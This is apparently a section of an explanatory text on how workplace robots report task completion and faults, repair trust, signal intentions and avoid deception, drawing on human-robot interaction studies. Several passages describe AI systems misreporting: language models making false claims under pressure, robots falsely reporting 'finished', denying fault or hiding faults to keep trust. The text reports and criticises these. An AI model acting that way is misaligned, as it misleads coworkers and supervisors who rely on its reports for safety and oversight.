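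Ren and colleagues provide more direct evidence from software, where they elicited false statements from language models under pressure. A language model that writes a robot's reports might do the same if its instructions stress that every task must be completed. The rates don't carry over, because pressure in an instruction is different from a reward in training, and a robot's software can block a report of "finished" until a sensor confirms the result. A programmer can often rerun a test within seconds of a software agent's false claim, but a box left on the wrong ward may go unnoticed until someone needs its contents.

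A better target would reward verified results and penalize false claims. If a true "finished" earns 1 point, "cannot confirm" earns 0 and a false "finished" costs *k* points, then, by the same reasoning as for relying on a report, "finished" pays only when the probability of success exceeds

*k* / (1 + *k*)

A penalty of 9 points sets this threshold at 90 percent if someone checks every claim. If inspectors check only one claim in ten, and unchecked false claims still earn their point, the penalty must be 99 points to have the same effect. Few contracts are likely to be that harsh, so it may be easier to check more claims, or to vary the incentive in tests and see whether the reports change.

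### Claims made before the task

A robot can also report in advance how well it expects to do a task, which researchers call proficiency self-assessment. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) found in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* that participants left significantly more control to a robot when it rated itself "good" or "very good" at a task than when it rated itself "bad" or "very bad". Some still used the automatic mode after a poor rating, though much less often.

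Self-ratings can help people decide which jobs to give a robot, but a poor rating won't always stop someone from using it. People who follow accurate ratings would probably follow inflated ones too. Inflation would most likely come from a robot using its average success rate on familiar work to rate itself on a new job. For example, a robot that succeeds at 90 percent of its usual jobs overclaims if it gives the same figure for a new job at which it succeeds half the time.

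This error carries over into the completion report. If *p* is the probability of success before the task, the probability after the example's checker has passed the result is

P(success | pass) = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*))

The probability that a "finished" report is true is 97 percent when *p*, the robot's success rate on the job, is 0.9, but 76 percent when *p* is 0.5. Software that uses the 0.9 rate from a familiar job on a new job where the rate is 0.5 would report "finished, 97 percent certain" when only about three in four such reports are true. A supervisor can find the mismatch by comparing the robot's ratings with inspected results for each type of job. Until there are enough results for a new job, the robot should rate its ability as "unknown".

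## Telling coworkers about a failure

Detecting a failure helps coworkers only if they hear about it in time and understand what to do. Fault disclosure means telling people what has gone wrong and how they should respond. Much of this depends on careful wording, but the harder problem is that the message that best preserves people's trust in a robot may not be the most honest one.

### What the message should contain

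A useful disclosure covers what failed, what the robot can still do, what the person should do, and how sure the robot's software is. Take the hospital robot whose wheels sometimes restart without a command. Suppose a motion sensor on its frame has registered three restarts since the morning, and the robot is now outside ward 4 with medicines on board. A designer could give it this message:

> Sorry, I'm having a technical problem. I'll be on my way again soon!

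Or this one:

> Keep two metres away. My wheels may start without warning. I can't finish this delivery, and the medicines for ward 4 are still on board. A technician is coming to unload them. My wheels have moved three times while I was parked, and the cause is unknown.

A nurse can't tell from the first message whether the robot has a flat battery or a dangerous fault. The word "soon" is also unjustified, because the software has no evidence that the problem will clear, and the word may encourage her to wait beside the robot.

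The second message starts with the instruction to keep away because someone walking past may hear only a few words. It also includes an instruction for the ward to get the medicines another way if they are urgent. It separates the three movements the sensor measured from their cause, which nobody knows yet. A percentage would add little here, since the nurse should keep away whether the chance of another restart is 20 percent or 80. It would be more useful for a doubtful delivery, where "probably on the table, please check" leads to a different action from "delivered".

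The full message takes too long to repeat aloud all day. The loudspeaker could repeat the first two sentences while a screen shows the rest. The robot should also cut power to its wheels, since neither the loudspeaker nor the screen replaces that.

The worker at the Washington bottling plant died after reaching under a vehicle to clear an obstacle. A robot should therefore ask people to touch it only when something other than its own report ensures that it can't move.

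### A robot that reported its own mistakes

Tabatabaei and colleagues tested how people respond when a robot acknowledges a failure. Fifty-four people, mainly students and university staff, each solved six Tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot called TIAGo. The person and the robot took turns placing flat shapes on a printed outline. The first puzzle went smoothly. In the second, fourth and sixth, the researchers made the robot fail in one of three ways:

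- Freezing: it stopped for 15 seconds while holding a piece.
- Planning: it put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged.
- Grasping: it didn't fully close its gripper, and carried on moving as if it held the piece.

Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each kind of failure once. The robot's response also varied by its level of awareness. With no awareness, it carried on in silence. With partial awareness, it announced that "something might have gone wrong with me", apologised, and asked the person to make any fixes. With full awareness, it named the mistake (for example, "I didn't fully close my gripper, so I couldn't place the object") and apologised. It also corrected planning and grasping failures itself.

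Participants rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed, from 1 to 7. Mean trust was 6.66 after the first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. When the robot acknowledged a grasping or planning failure, people trusted it significantly more than when it stayed silent. Acknowledging a freeze made no significant difference to trust.

Partial and full awareness did not differ significantly for any of the failures, even though full awareness also included repairing two of them. A vague admission may therefore provide most of the benefit, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest difference. In an earlier study, which Tabatabaei and colleagues review, LeMasurier and colleagues found that detailed explanations were more effective than generic acknowledgements.

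Both kinds of message contained an apology, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of politeness. The researchers had also told participants that the robot could detect some of its mistakes and would try to correct those it fully detected. That may have made silence look worse than it would in a workplace where nobody expects a robot to notice its mistakes.

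The participants' comments give a more practical reason to disclose failures. After a silent failure, one was "unsure whether to help or not". Another saw the robot put a piece in the wrong place and thought the mistake was their own. A packer could similarly waste time rechecking a correct order because a robot had brought the wrong box without reporting it. Some people found the partial message clear and were glad to help, while others felt the robot was passing its work to them.

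Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that calling a short freeze a failure may lower trust, because people might otherwise accept it as processing time. At one point they write that it did lower trust, but their tests found no significant difference. The timing may also explain the result, because the robot reported the freeze after it was over, when the participant had nothing left to decide. A message during the 15-second freeze about whether to wait might have been more useful, but the experiment didn't include one.

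The fall in trust from 6.66 to 5.69 was not necessarily bad, because much of it may have been people correcting an overestimate. The first rating followed a single puzzle, in which the robot normally placed four pieces. A robot that fails at one placement in five would still get four right in a row about 41 percent of the time, so near-perfect trust was premature.

### Denials, apologies and explanations

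A less candid message did better in an experiment on simulated hospital deliveries. For *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) recruited 19 people online and analysed data from 16. In each of 60 trials, the participant either let a robot deliver medicines by itself or steered it by remote control, and then did a counting task. Robots working alone succeeded 75 percent of the time. After a failure, the participant saw one of four kinds of message.

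The researchers did not observe trust directly. They fitted a statistical model in which each person's trust was either high or low, and estimated from people's choices how likely it was to change after each event:

| Message after a failure | Example | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | "I didn't make a mistake. No one was there to get the delivery." | 0.88 | 0 |
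| Short explanation | "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery." | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | A smudge on the cameras confused the system, and staff have cleaned the lens | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology with promise | "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Of the messages, denial preserved trust best and the long explanation restored it best. A successful delivery did more to restore trust than any message, turning low trust into high trust with probability 0.21.

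These estimates are rough because the sixteen participants completed only 960 trials. Even if they had always let the robot work alone, it would have failed only about 240 times, split among four messages. The gap between 0.88 and 0.83 could easily be chance. The long explanation combined a cause, a repair and, in one version, an assurance that the problem would not recur, so it isn't clear which part helped.

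The scoring rules show why preserving trust can be the wrong aim. Participants earned 50 points when a robot working alone succeeded, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for steering it themselves. Letting the robot work alone was therefore worth, on average,

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

which is 17.5 points less than steering it. The robot would have needed a success rate above about 87 percent to be the better choice. Steering took more effort, which the points ignored, but someone following the instruction to maximise their score should have steered every time. Denial was the message most likely to keep people making the costlier choice.

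The effect could grow with repeated failures. If the model's estimates held for three failures in a row, someone who began with high trust would have a 68% chance of keeping it throughout if the robot denied fault each time, and a 30% chance if it apologised and promised each time. Three failures in a row are a good reason to suspect a fault, so the lower figure is probably closer to what a supervisor should want.

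A message that preserves trust is helpful if the robot deserves that trust. If the robots had succeeded 95 percent of the time, people who gave up on them after one failure would have lost points. But people can't tell from a fixed message whether the robot that failed is usually reliable. Designers should therefore choose a message that the evidence supports, even if trust falls as a result.

A robot may still deny that a failure was its fault. If its log shows that it reached the right room and waited ten minutes, "no one was there" is accurate and useful, because the failure is weak evidence about the robot. If nobody checked, the same sentence claims more than is known. If the log shows that the robot went to the wrong room, the sentence deceives anyone who believes it. Mangalindan and colleagues likewise advise against denial when the robot is at fault.

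Other experiments found denial much less effective. Thomas, in *Robots who goof*, describes a University of Michigan study in which 164 people checked the work of a virtual robot that loaded boxes and sometimes picked the wrong one. People judged the robot more honest and more concerned for them when it said "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" than when it denied the mistake. The explanation, "I see that was the wrong serial number", raised its perceived honesty the most. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) found denials consistently the least effective response to repeated failures, while apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), denial has sometimes done worse than making no attempt to repair trust.

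One likely reason for the difference is that the people checking boxes could see whether the robot had picked the wrong one, while those in the delivery experiment couldn't check whether someone had been in the room. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming external factors also worked, repairing trust best after a robot departed from a person's instructions. If denials work mainly when people can't check them, they are most tempting to use in delivery robots, which do much of their work out of sight.

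The studies also measured different things. The Michigan researchers asked what people thought of the robot, while the delivery model relied on whether people used it. A worker might consider a robot dishonest and still send it because she is busy.

Apologies can also raise trust without giving people any new evidence. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on tasks modelled on construction work. Average trust reached 76.5 out of 100 when the robot delivered bricks successfully and fell to 57.0 after a failed delivery. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44 percent of the loss. In a second task, where the robot counted bricks, the recovery was 38 percent.

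Ratings of the robot's warmth recovered more than ratings of its competence, but both rose, even though the robot's performance had not improved. Every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery might have come with time alone. Still, a designer who wants people to judge a robot by its record should be wary of adding a sad face. A brief "sorry" is less of a problem in a message that also gives the fault and the instruction.

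### Promises and repeated failures

A promise is a claim about future reliability, which makes it riskier than an apology. If a delivery robot fails a quarter of the time and nothing about it has changed, the chance that it gets through its next ten deliveries without a failure is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6%

"It won't happen again" is therefore overclaiming, even if people like hearing it. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. But *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) found that a promise followed by another failure lowered trust significantly more than a general apology did. The failures in that online study were mismatches between the robot's speech and its nonverbal behaviour, so the size of the effect may differ for a late delivery.

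If someone has fixed the fault, the message can report the repair instead of promising a result: "A technician replaced the scanner at 14:20. It has passed 20 test runs." This statement is true, and a supervisor can check it. The tests are limited evidence, though, because 20 runs without a failure rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 14 percent.

When a robot keeps failing, nothing it says seems to restore its coworkers' trust for long. The University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023) reports on an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes. After the third mistake, no apology, denial, explanation or promise had fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Robert warned that workers may start to work around such a robot, which could hurt their own performance.

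Esterwood concluded that a robot should master a task before it tries to repair trust, or it may lose that trust for good. Another lesson is that people were right not to be persuaded by the robot's attempts to regain their trust. A fleet should take robots off a job after they have failed at it three times, and give coworkers a reason to trust them again only once the robots are repaired.

### When the failure happens out of sight

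People in the puzzle experiment could usually see that something had gone wrong, but a nurse waiting for a robot on another floor can't. Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026) studied this situation with two robots in *Bridging the Awareness Gap*. A mobile robot with an arm fetched water, chips or fruit from another room for each of 30 participants. In one condition, the mobile robot dealt with failures silently and reported one only if the whole task failed. In the other, a humanoid robot beside the participant gave live updates such as "searching" or "grasping". When something went wrong, the humanoid told the participant and asked whether to try again.

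Most participants (83 percent) preferred the updates. Participants rated the system's dependability at 4.18 out of 5 with updates and 3.36 without. Starting the task took about 16 seconds longer with updates, mostly because of the extra conversation, but neither total time nor the success rate (90 percent with updates, 87 percent without) differed significantly.

When robots are equally successful, higher dependability ratings alone don't show whether the updates inflated trust. The higher ratings could be justified, because a robot that reports its failures lets people make other plans.

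The updates took up people's attention, which is a bigger drawback in a hospital than in a home. Participants had their attention on the task for 84.6 percent of the time that the robot was working, compared with 15.8 percent without updates. Zhao and colleagues count this as engagement, but a nurse sends a robot for linen so that she can do something else. The researchers did not test messages that appear only when something fails, which might give her most of the benefit without the interruptions. A sensible rule would be to report a failure once it changes a delivery's arrival time enough to affect the plans of the person waiting for it.

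It is also unclear whether robots should ask before trying again. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe a study by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without permission restored more trust than those that waited for approval. Asking permission makes sense when a second attempt could break something or delay an urgent job, but it probably just takes up time when a robot has dropped a bag of chips.

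Zhao and colleagues recommend describing the task rather than passing on raw data. For example, "trying to pick up the bottle again" is better than a list of motor currents because a coworker can act on it without knowing how the arm works.

### Instructions and claims to know best

A disclosure often includes an instruction, and people respond differently to instructions than to a robot's claims about what it knows. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) showed 151 people online a task in which they and a robot had to carry a table through a door. It was better for the robot to face the door so that its sensors could detect the exit, but the researchers set up the task so that people would prefer the other direction.

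When the robot disagreed only by turning the table the other way, 60 percent of people eventually adopted its plan. When it could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79 percent did, although the difference was not statistically significant. When it could give a direct instruction, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone did.

Trust was about the same after the instruction as without speech, but the researchers could not show the same for the claim to know best. Several participants didn't believe that claim, and one commented that "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up with 52 people, the researchers removed "I think" to make the robot sound more assertive, but trust didn't improve.

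The robot did have the better plan, so people disbelieved a true statement. But they had no way to check it, and the robot gave no reason. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast this with a driving study by Koo and colleagues, in which people drove better when messages gave a reason they could check, such as an obstacle ahead. A robot that can't get through a corridor will probably persuade people better with "a trolley is blocking the door" than with "my route planner is highly reliable".

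The finding that everyone followed the instruction is less reassuring. The task took place on a screen, where nobody could get hurt, so coworkers might be more sceptical of a real robot. But if people follow instructions this readily, a wrong one could do more harm than a wrong explanation. A robot needs little evidence to say "Keep clear", since a false alarm only causes a detour, but it needs much more to say "You can pass now", because a mistake could injure someone.

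### Kinds of robot deception

A false message about a failure can involve any of the three kinds of robot deception that Danaher distinguishes. External state deception misleads people about something outside the robot, such as whether a parcel is on a table. Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks. Hidden state deception conceals an ability or inner state that it has.

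Danaher argues that superficial deception often isn't deception. He reasons that we judge other people's feelings by their behaviour, so we should judge a robot's the same way, provided that its behaviour is consistent. Even if he is right about feelings, this doesn't excuse a false fault report, because engineers can test whether a scanner works, however the robot behaves.

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people to judge one of three written scenarios. They rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100:

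| Kind of deception | Scenario | Approval | Deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state | A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | +22.7 | 62.4 |
| Superficial state | A robot in a shop complains of feeling sore and underpaid while carrying a couch | −39.3 | 60.4 |
| Hidden state | A cleaning robot in a rented house secretly records video of a guest | −74.6 | 78.3 |

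People found the first two scenarios about equally deceptive but approved only of the first. Most of those who justified it saw it as a way to spare the woman harm or pain. In the recording scenario, most people thought someone besides the robot was being deceptive, usually the owner or manager of the house.

This ranking may reflect motives more than kinds of deception, because each kind appeared in only one scenario. The external state deception was a lie to comfort a patient, while the hidden state deception was spying. Falsely reporting a delivery to protect a supplier's bonus would also be external state deception, but people would probably approve of it much less than the lie to the patient.

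The couch scenario is the closest to a fault report. The robot's complaint was a joke meant to build friendship, but it suggested a physical problem that the robot didn't have. A worker called Anita believed it, told the robot to stop, and asked a colleague to help her carry the couch, so two people did the heavy lifting that the robot was there to do. Robots that work alongside people should not express tiredness or pain unless the words correspond to something real, such as an overheating motor. Even then, "motor too hot, stopping for ten minutes" is clearer.

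Some faults fit more than one category. If a robot's scanner has failed and its lamp stays green, the robot is both hiding a fault and feigning a working scanner. The distinction doesn't matter to the person in front of the robot, who needs to know whether it can detect her.

### Whether to withhold minor faults

Leaving some faults unannounced may be reasonable. Suppose 40 robots in a warehouse each pause briefly ten times in an eight-hour shift. If they announced every pause, coworkers would hear 400 messages, or one every 72 seconds, and would probably stop listening. As with false alarms, this could make them slower to respond when a message matters.

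A message can also cause needless worry. A patient who hears that one of a robot's sensors has failed might refuse to share a lift with it, even if a second sensor does the same job and the robot can work safely. Isaac and Bridewell also argue, according to Danaher, that robotic deception is acceptable when it serves a greater good. The approval for the lie to the woman with Alzheimer's suggests that many people agree in some cases.

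But these are mostly arguments for telling someone other than the coworker. The robot can record every pause and send the sensor fault to a technician without announcing either in the corridor. A coworker needs to hear about a fault if it would change what she does, for example whether she waits, takes another route or carries the item herself. By this test, a robot need not mention a two-second pause, but one that has blocked a doorway for a minute should show whether it is likely to move.

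Not reporting a fault is also different from signalling that there is none. If staff have learned that a green lamp means both sensors work, the lamp must change when one fails, even if the robot is still safe. Leaving it green to avoid bothering staff with an unimportant fault would be a false report.

Someone should check which faults are classed as "minor", too. One unexplained restart might be a sensor error, but three in a morning suggest a dangerous fault, and software that discards each one as minor would miss the pattern. Manufacturers also have a reason to class faults as minor, since fewer reported faults make their robots look better. The hospital or warehouse should therefore agree in advance on which faults the robots don't have to announce, and have someone review the records regularly.

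When someone asks about a robot's condition, the answer should include the faults it withheld. A nurse who asks whether the robot has had any problems today has a reason for asking, and answering "no" would be a lie if the robot had withheld a fault.

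## Showing what the robot will do next

A coworker who meets a robot in a corridor usually needs to know where it will go next more than whether it has a fault. If she expects it to turn left and it drives straight on, she may step into its path even though the robot is working properly. Robots can signal their next move with lights, arrows projected onto the floor, speech, gestures or the way they move. Unlike a battery reading, these signals can be true when given and then become false because the robot changes its plan.

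### Legible and predictable motion

Legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer the robot's goal or message from what it shows. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines legible motion as motion that lets someone who doesn't know the goal infer it early, and predictable motion as motion that matches what someone who knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict. A robot that drives straight to one of two neighbouring shelves is predictable, but its path at the start looks much the same whichever shelf it is going to. Swinging out towards the correct shelf first is less expected but reveals the goal sooner.

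The formulas, as set out by Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. If the path so far would be a sensible start to one trip and a wasteful start to another, the observer favours the first. Once the robot has moved from its start *S* to a point *Q*, the probability that the observer gives to a goal *G* is

P(*G* | path from *S* to *Q*) = exp[*V*(*S*, *G*) − *V*(*Q*, *G*)] × P(*G*) / *Z*

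*V*(*S*, *G*) is the lowest cost of any route from the start to the goal, and *V*(*Q*, *G*) is the lowest cost of any route from the robot's current position to the goal. P(*G*) is the probability the observer gave the goal before the robot moved. *Z* is the sum of the top line over all possible goals, which makes the probabilities add to 1. The cost of the path already driven is the same for every goal, so it cancels out.

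The legibility of a whole movement is the average probability that the observer gives to the real goal, *R*, with more weight on the early part:

Legibility = ∫ P(*R* | path up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integrals run from the start of the movement to its end at time *T*. The weight *f*(*t*) can be *T* − *t*, which is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end. Predictability equals exp(−*C*), where *C* is the total cost of the path.

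### Two shelves

Suppose a robot starts on an open floor with two shelves 12 metres ahead, one 5 metres to the left and the other 5 metres to the right, so each is 13 metres away in a straight line. The robot is going to the right-hand shelf, but the observer considers both shelves equally likely. Let the cost of a path be its length in metres.

If it drives straight there, after 2.6 metres it will be 1 metre to the right and 2.4 metres forward. It is then 10.4 metres from the right-hand shelf and 11.32 from the left-hand one, so

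P(right) = e^(13 − 10.4) / (e^(13 − 10.4) + e^(13 − 11.32)) ≈ 0.72

Now suppose it curves to the right first, so that after 2.6 metres it is 2.4 metres to the right and only 1 metre forward. It is 11.30 metres from the right-hand shelf and 13.26 from the other:

P(right) = e^(13 − 11.30) / (e^(13 − 11.30) + e^(13 − 13.26)) ≈ 0.88

The table follows both routes, treating the curve as two straight stretches.

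| Distance driven | P(right), straight route | P(right), early curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 m | 72% | 88% |
| 5.2 m | 90% | 95% |
| 7.8 m | 98% | 99% |
| 10.4 m | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Weighting the four rows by 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives approximate legibility scores of 0.85 for the straight route and 0.93 for the curve. The curve is 0.9 metres longer, and the straight route is about 2.5 times as predictable. Nearly all the curve's benefit comes in the first few metres, when a coworker has the most time to react.

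A bigger curve would score higher, but at some point the formula stops predicting how people respond. Dragan and Srinivasa showed 297 people online a video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and asked them to stop it when they were confident where the dot was going. Moderate exaggeration helped, but further exaggeration brought no extra benefit. In a follow-up with 90 people, the most exaggerated path left viewers less confident than the moderate one and more inclined to think that the robot was going to neither goal, so a cart that swings too far may look broken.

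Legibility also depends on the observer's viewing angle. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) found this in *A new approach to evaluating legibility* by stopping recordings of a robot arm partway through a movement and asking people to guess its goal. A robot's swing to the right is probably easy to see from the front and much harder to see from the side, where the robot only seems to move slightly nearer or farther away.

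### Passing people in a hallway

Someone walking towards a robot in a hallway can already see that it is heading for the other end, but she needs to know which side it will pass her on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested whether robots should show their passing side instead of their destination. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a 2-metre-wide hallway, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot repeatedly came the other way. Each person encountered five versions of the robot's steering software.

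The researchers calculated how long before their closest approach the robot and the participant were on course to pass safely, at least 0.8 metres apart. They also asked participants to rate the robot's competence from 1 to 9.

| What the robot's motion conveyed | Time before closest approach | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the side that was emerging | 1.63 s | 5.75 |
| Passing side, adapted to the walker's predicted path | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
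| Passing side, chosen at random and then fixed | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| Nothing (the robot only avoided collisions) | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |

Showing the robot's destination was no better than showing nothing, since the efficient path down a hallway already points at the far end. Participants complained that this version "ignored my location". People also changed speed less abruptly beside the three versions that showed which side the robot would pass on.

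Some of the improvement in these times may have come from the robot getting out of the way rather than from communication. The robots that settled the encounter earliest also did more of the avoiding, 23 percent for the best version against 9 percent for the one that showed its destination. Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot wanted to go did not differ significantly between versions. The random version is better evidence that signalling helps, because it committed to a side regardless of which one suited the walker and still settled encounters about a second earlier than the robot that showed nothing.

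Goyal and colleagues then recruited another 45 people, who listened to a recording and answered questions about it on a phone while walking. They walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11. The two adaptive versions still settled encounters 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot that showed nothing. But the distracted walkers' ratings did not differ significantly between robots, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

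In the model, distraction is a number λ that divides every cost. A large λ makes all goals look almost equally likely. With λ = 4 in the two-shelf example, the early curve raises the probability of the correct shelf to only 62 percent after 2.6 metres, while the straight route raises it to 56 percent. The experiment did not estimate λ for real walkers, and its robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second. A faster cart would leave a distracted person less time to notice where it was steering.

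### What warehouse workers watched

Most studies of robot motion use students or members of the public, who can walk away. *But Where Are You Going?!* (Fraune and Knepper) draws on five small studies at Amazon, where people move carts through the same aisles as robots for whole shifts. In one study, 16 workers walked behind and towards a robot while saying what they noticed. They commented most on the robot's lights, but the study was about the lights and the researchers kept asking about them. Apart from lights, workers commented on the robot's motion twice as often as on safety and four times as often as on any other feature.

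Workers used the robot's motion to judge its safety as well as its direction. After it stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, one concluded, "I think it could stop for a person." The stop was evidence that the brakes worked, but not that the sensors could detect someone. A robot that halts because a shiny floor confuses its scanner could give the same false reassurance, even though nobody designed the stop as a message.

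In another of the studies, 20 workers and managers acted out encounters with Proteus, a low robot that carries carts. The participants wanted to know which aisle a robot would enter and whether it would turn off before reaching them. One suggested putting a sign on the robot's back with the number of its destination. When participants played robots meeting someone head-on, they signalled their passing side with a wave or an imitation blinker, and none used legible motion. They also asked that robots keep to one side of the aisle, which shows the passing side without any extra movement.

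The workers were imagining what they wanted and nobody had tested their suggestions on the robots, so this doesn't show that legible motion would fail in a warehouse. But there may be little room for it. At the site one of the researchers observed, walkways were mostly 1.2 to 1.8 metres wide and carts were nearly as wide as the walkway, so a loaded robot there can't swing to one side to show where it is going. Workers also cared most about consistent motion, such as straight lines and few jerks, and an exaggerated curve is less predictable. A blinker is probably the better choice in such aisles.

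### Lights against speech and gesture

A blinker works only if people understand it. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a wheeled robot to send the same five messages. One used only the strip of lights on its base, and the other used NAO, a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which spoke, pointed and turned its head.

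| Message | Lights | NAO |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Green pulse | Sits still |
| Wants attention | Fast white pulse | Waves and asks for assistance |
| Turning left | Yellow light sweeping along the strip | Looks and points left, and says "Turning left" |
| Error | Red pulse, once a second | Shakes its head, crosses its arms and says that something went wrong |
| Path blocked | Red pulse, once a second | Points at the obstacle and asks people to clear it |

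Ninety-seven participants watched videos online, not counting people who failed attention checks, and another 139 watched the robot itself at the Deutsches Museum in Munich. After each message, participants chose what they thought the robot had communicated and rated how hard it was to understand.

On average, people answered 65% of questions correctly online and 35% in person. They answered 55% correctly with NAO and 42% with lights, so the setting made a bigger difference than the method. Accuracy fell most for lights between the online videos and the museum, though people understood the green idle light about equally well in both. The two groups were different people, and museum visitors answered in groups of 5 to 30, which may explain part of the drop. The museum was still an easy test, because partitions kept out distractions and a sound told visitors when each message began, a cue that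 a coworker carrying linen wouldn't get.

When NAO announced a turn, 77 percent of participants recognised it, compared with 33 percent when the yellow lights signalled it. The lights imitated a car's turn signal, but this apparently helped little on a robot. For requests for attention, the figures were 85 percent with NAO and 39 percent with lights. The gap was smallest for errors, at 91 and 77 percent, probably because people already associate red with trouble. Schreiter and colleagues recommend lights for simple states such as errors, and speech with gestures for directions. They call the two methods equally effective for errors, although NAO did significantly better in their test.

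The red light's problem was more serious than it appears from the error figures, because the same red pulse meant both "error" and "blocked". After an error, a coworker may need to keep away and call a technician, while a blocked robot needs someone to come close and move the obstacle. A coworker who recognised the red light correctly would still not know which to do. The wrong choice could be dangerous with the hospital robot whose wheels restart without a command.

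The questionnaire could not detect this confusion because it offered no answer such as "the path is blocked". In the blocked scene, 77 percent of people who saw the red light chose "error", compared with 54 percent when NAO spoke. The lower figure for speech is misleading because NAO had asked for help, so people who answered that it wanted attention had understood it quite well. Pointing can show where a problem is but cannot explain it without words. With speech removed, only 28 percent chose "error", and some took NAO's pointing for a request for attention.

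### Text, sound, lights and body movement

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared more signal channels on one robot, the four-legged Spot. In an online study, 210 people watched short videos of Spot at a crossing, turning, passing someone or starting to move, and predicted what it would do next. Its body signals included leaning into a turn and bowing to let someone pass.

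| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken phrase | 82% |
| Written phrase | 88% |

People who saw no signal did no better than guessing among the six possible answers, yet their average confidence was 4.7 out of 7. Body movement tripled accuracy and slightly lowered confidence, to 4.2. Both changes are improvements, because people who are mostly wrong should be less confident.

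The high scores for words partly reflect how the test was set up. The robot displayed phrases such as "TURNING LEFT", and one of the possible answers was "Turn Left", so participants could answer partly by matching words. The videos also enlarged the display. On a real ward, a nurse may be behind the robot, speak another language or be listening to a patient. Adding a matching signal to words did not make predictions more accurate, though it raised confidence a little.

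Some videos gave conflicting cues, such as text announcing a right turn while the body turned left. Viewers were less confident when signals conflicted than when they matched, and the drop was larger when the body contradicted words or lights than when two explicit signals disagreed. But viewers were no less confident than when there was no signal at all, and their trust fell only slightly. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that conflicts do limited harm. It may be a safety problem, though, because people who see a robot contradict itself should become much less sure and keep clear. If they stay confident, they may act on whichever cue they noticed first.

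There is less evidence on arrows projected onto the floor. According to *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025), Hetherington and colleagues found that people accepted projected arrows better than flashing lights as signals of a robot's motion, though people may accept an arrow without understanding it correctly. An arrow on the floor also avoids the ambiguity of a spoken "left", which could mean the robot's left or the listener's. However, sunlight, clutter or a person's feet could hide the arrow.

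| Channel | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | Simple states that people already link to a colour | Directions are easy to misread, and one colour may cover several problems |
| Floor projection | The direction and place of the next movement | Needs a visible stretch of floor |
| Speech | A specific intention or request | Noise, language and constant interruption |
| Gesture | Pointing at a place or obstacle | Ambiguous without words |
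| Motion | Passing side, when there is room to move | Needs space, and people may read too much into it |

The best channel can change as people get used to a robot. The same 2025 paper describes a study that Bautista and colleagues ran in a narrow hallway. New users strongly preferred instructions such as "Please continue moving forwards", while experienced users preferred the less intrusive "I will move out of the way". Coworkers soon become experienced users but visitors and patients don't, so a hospital robot may need to speak to visitors and patients even after its lights are enough for staff.

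### Spoken plans

Speech can also describe several steps ahead, but the order of the steps affects how soon a listener understands. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, simulated a warehouse robot that had to collect two coloured objects and leave by one of three doors. Ten participants read its plan one step at a time and guessed its goal. With the most informative steps first, 85 percent of guesses were correct after about two steps, or 20 percent of the plan. To reach the same accuracy, participants needed about half the plan when they read it backwards and almost all of it when they read it from first step to last.

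A step is informative if it belongs to the robot's plan but to few of the alternatives. "I will navigate to the central corridor" is uninformative because it fits almost any plan. If there are four equally likely goals and only one involves the bottom door, mentioning that door raises the probability of the right goal from 25 to 100 percent. The method gives any step outside the robot's plan a score of minus infinity, so the robot can never choose a false statement, even a persuasive one.

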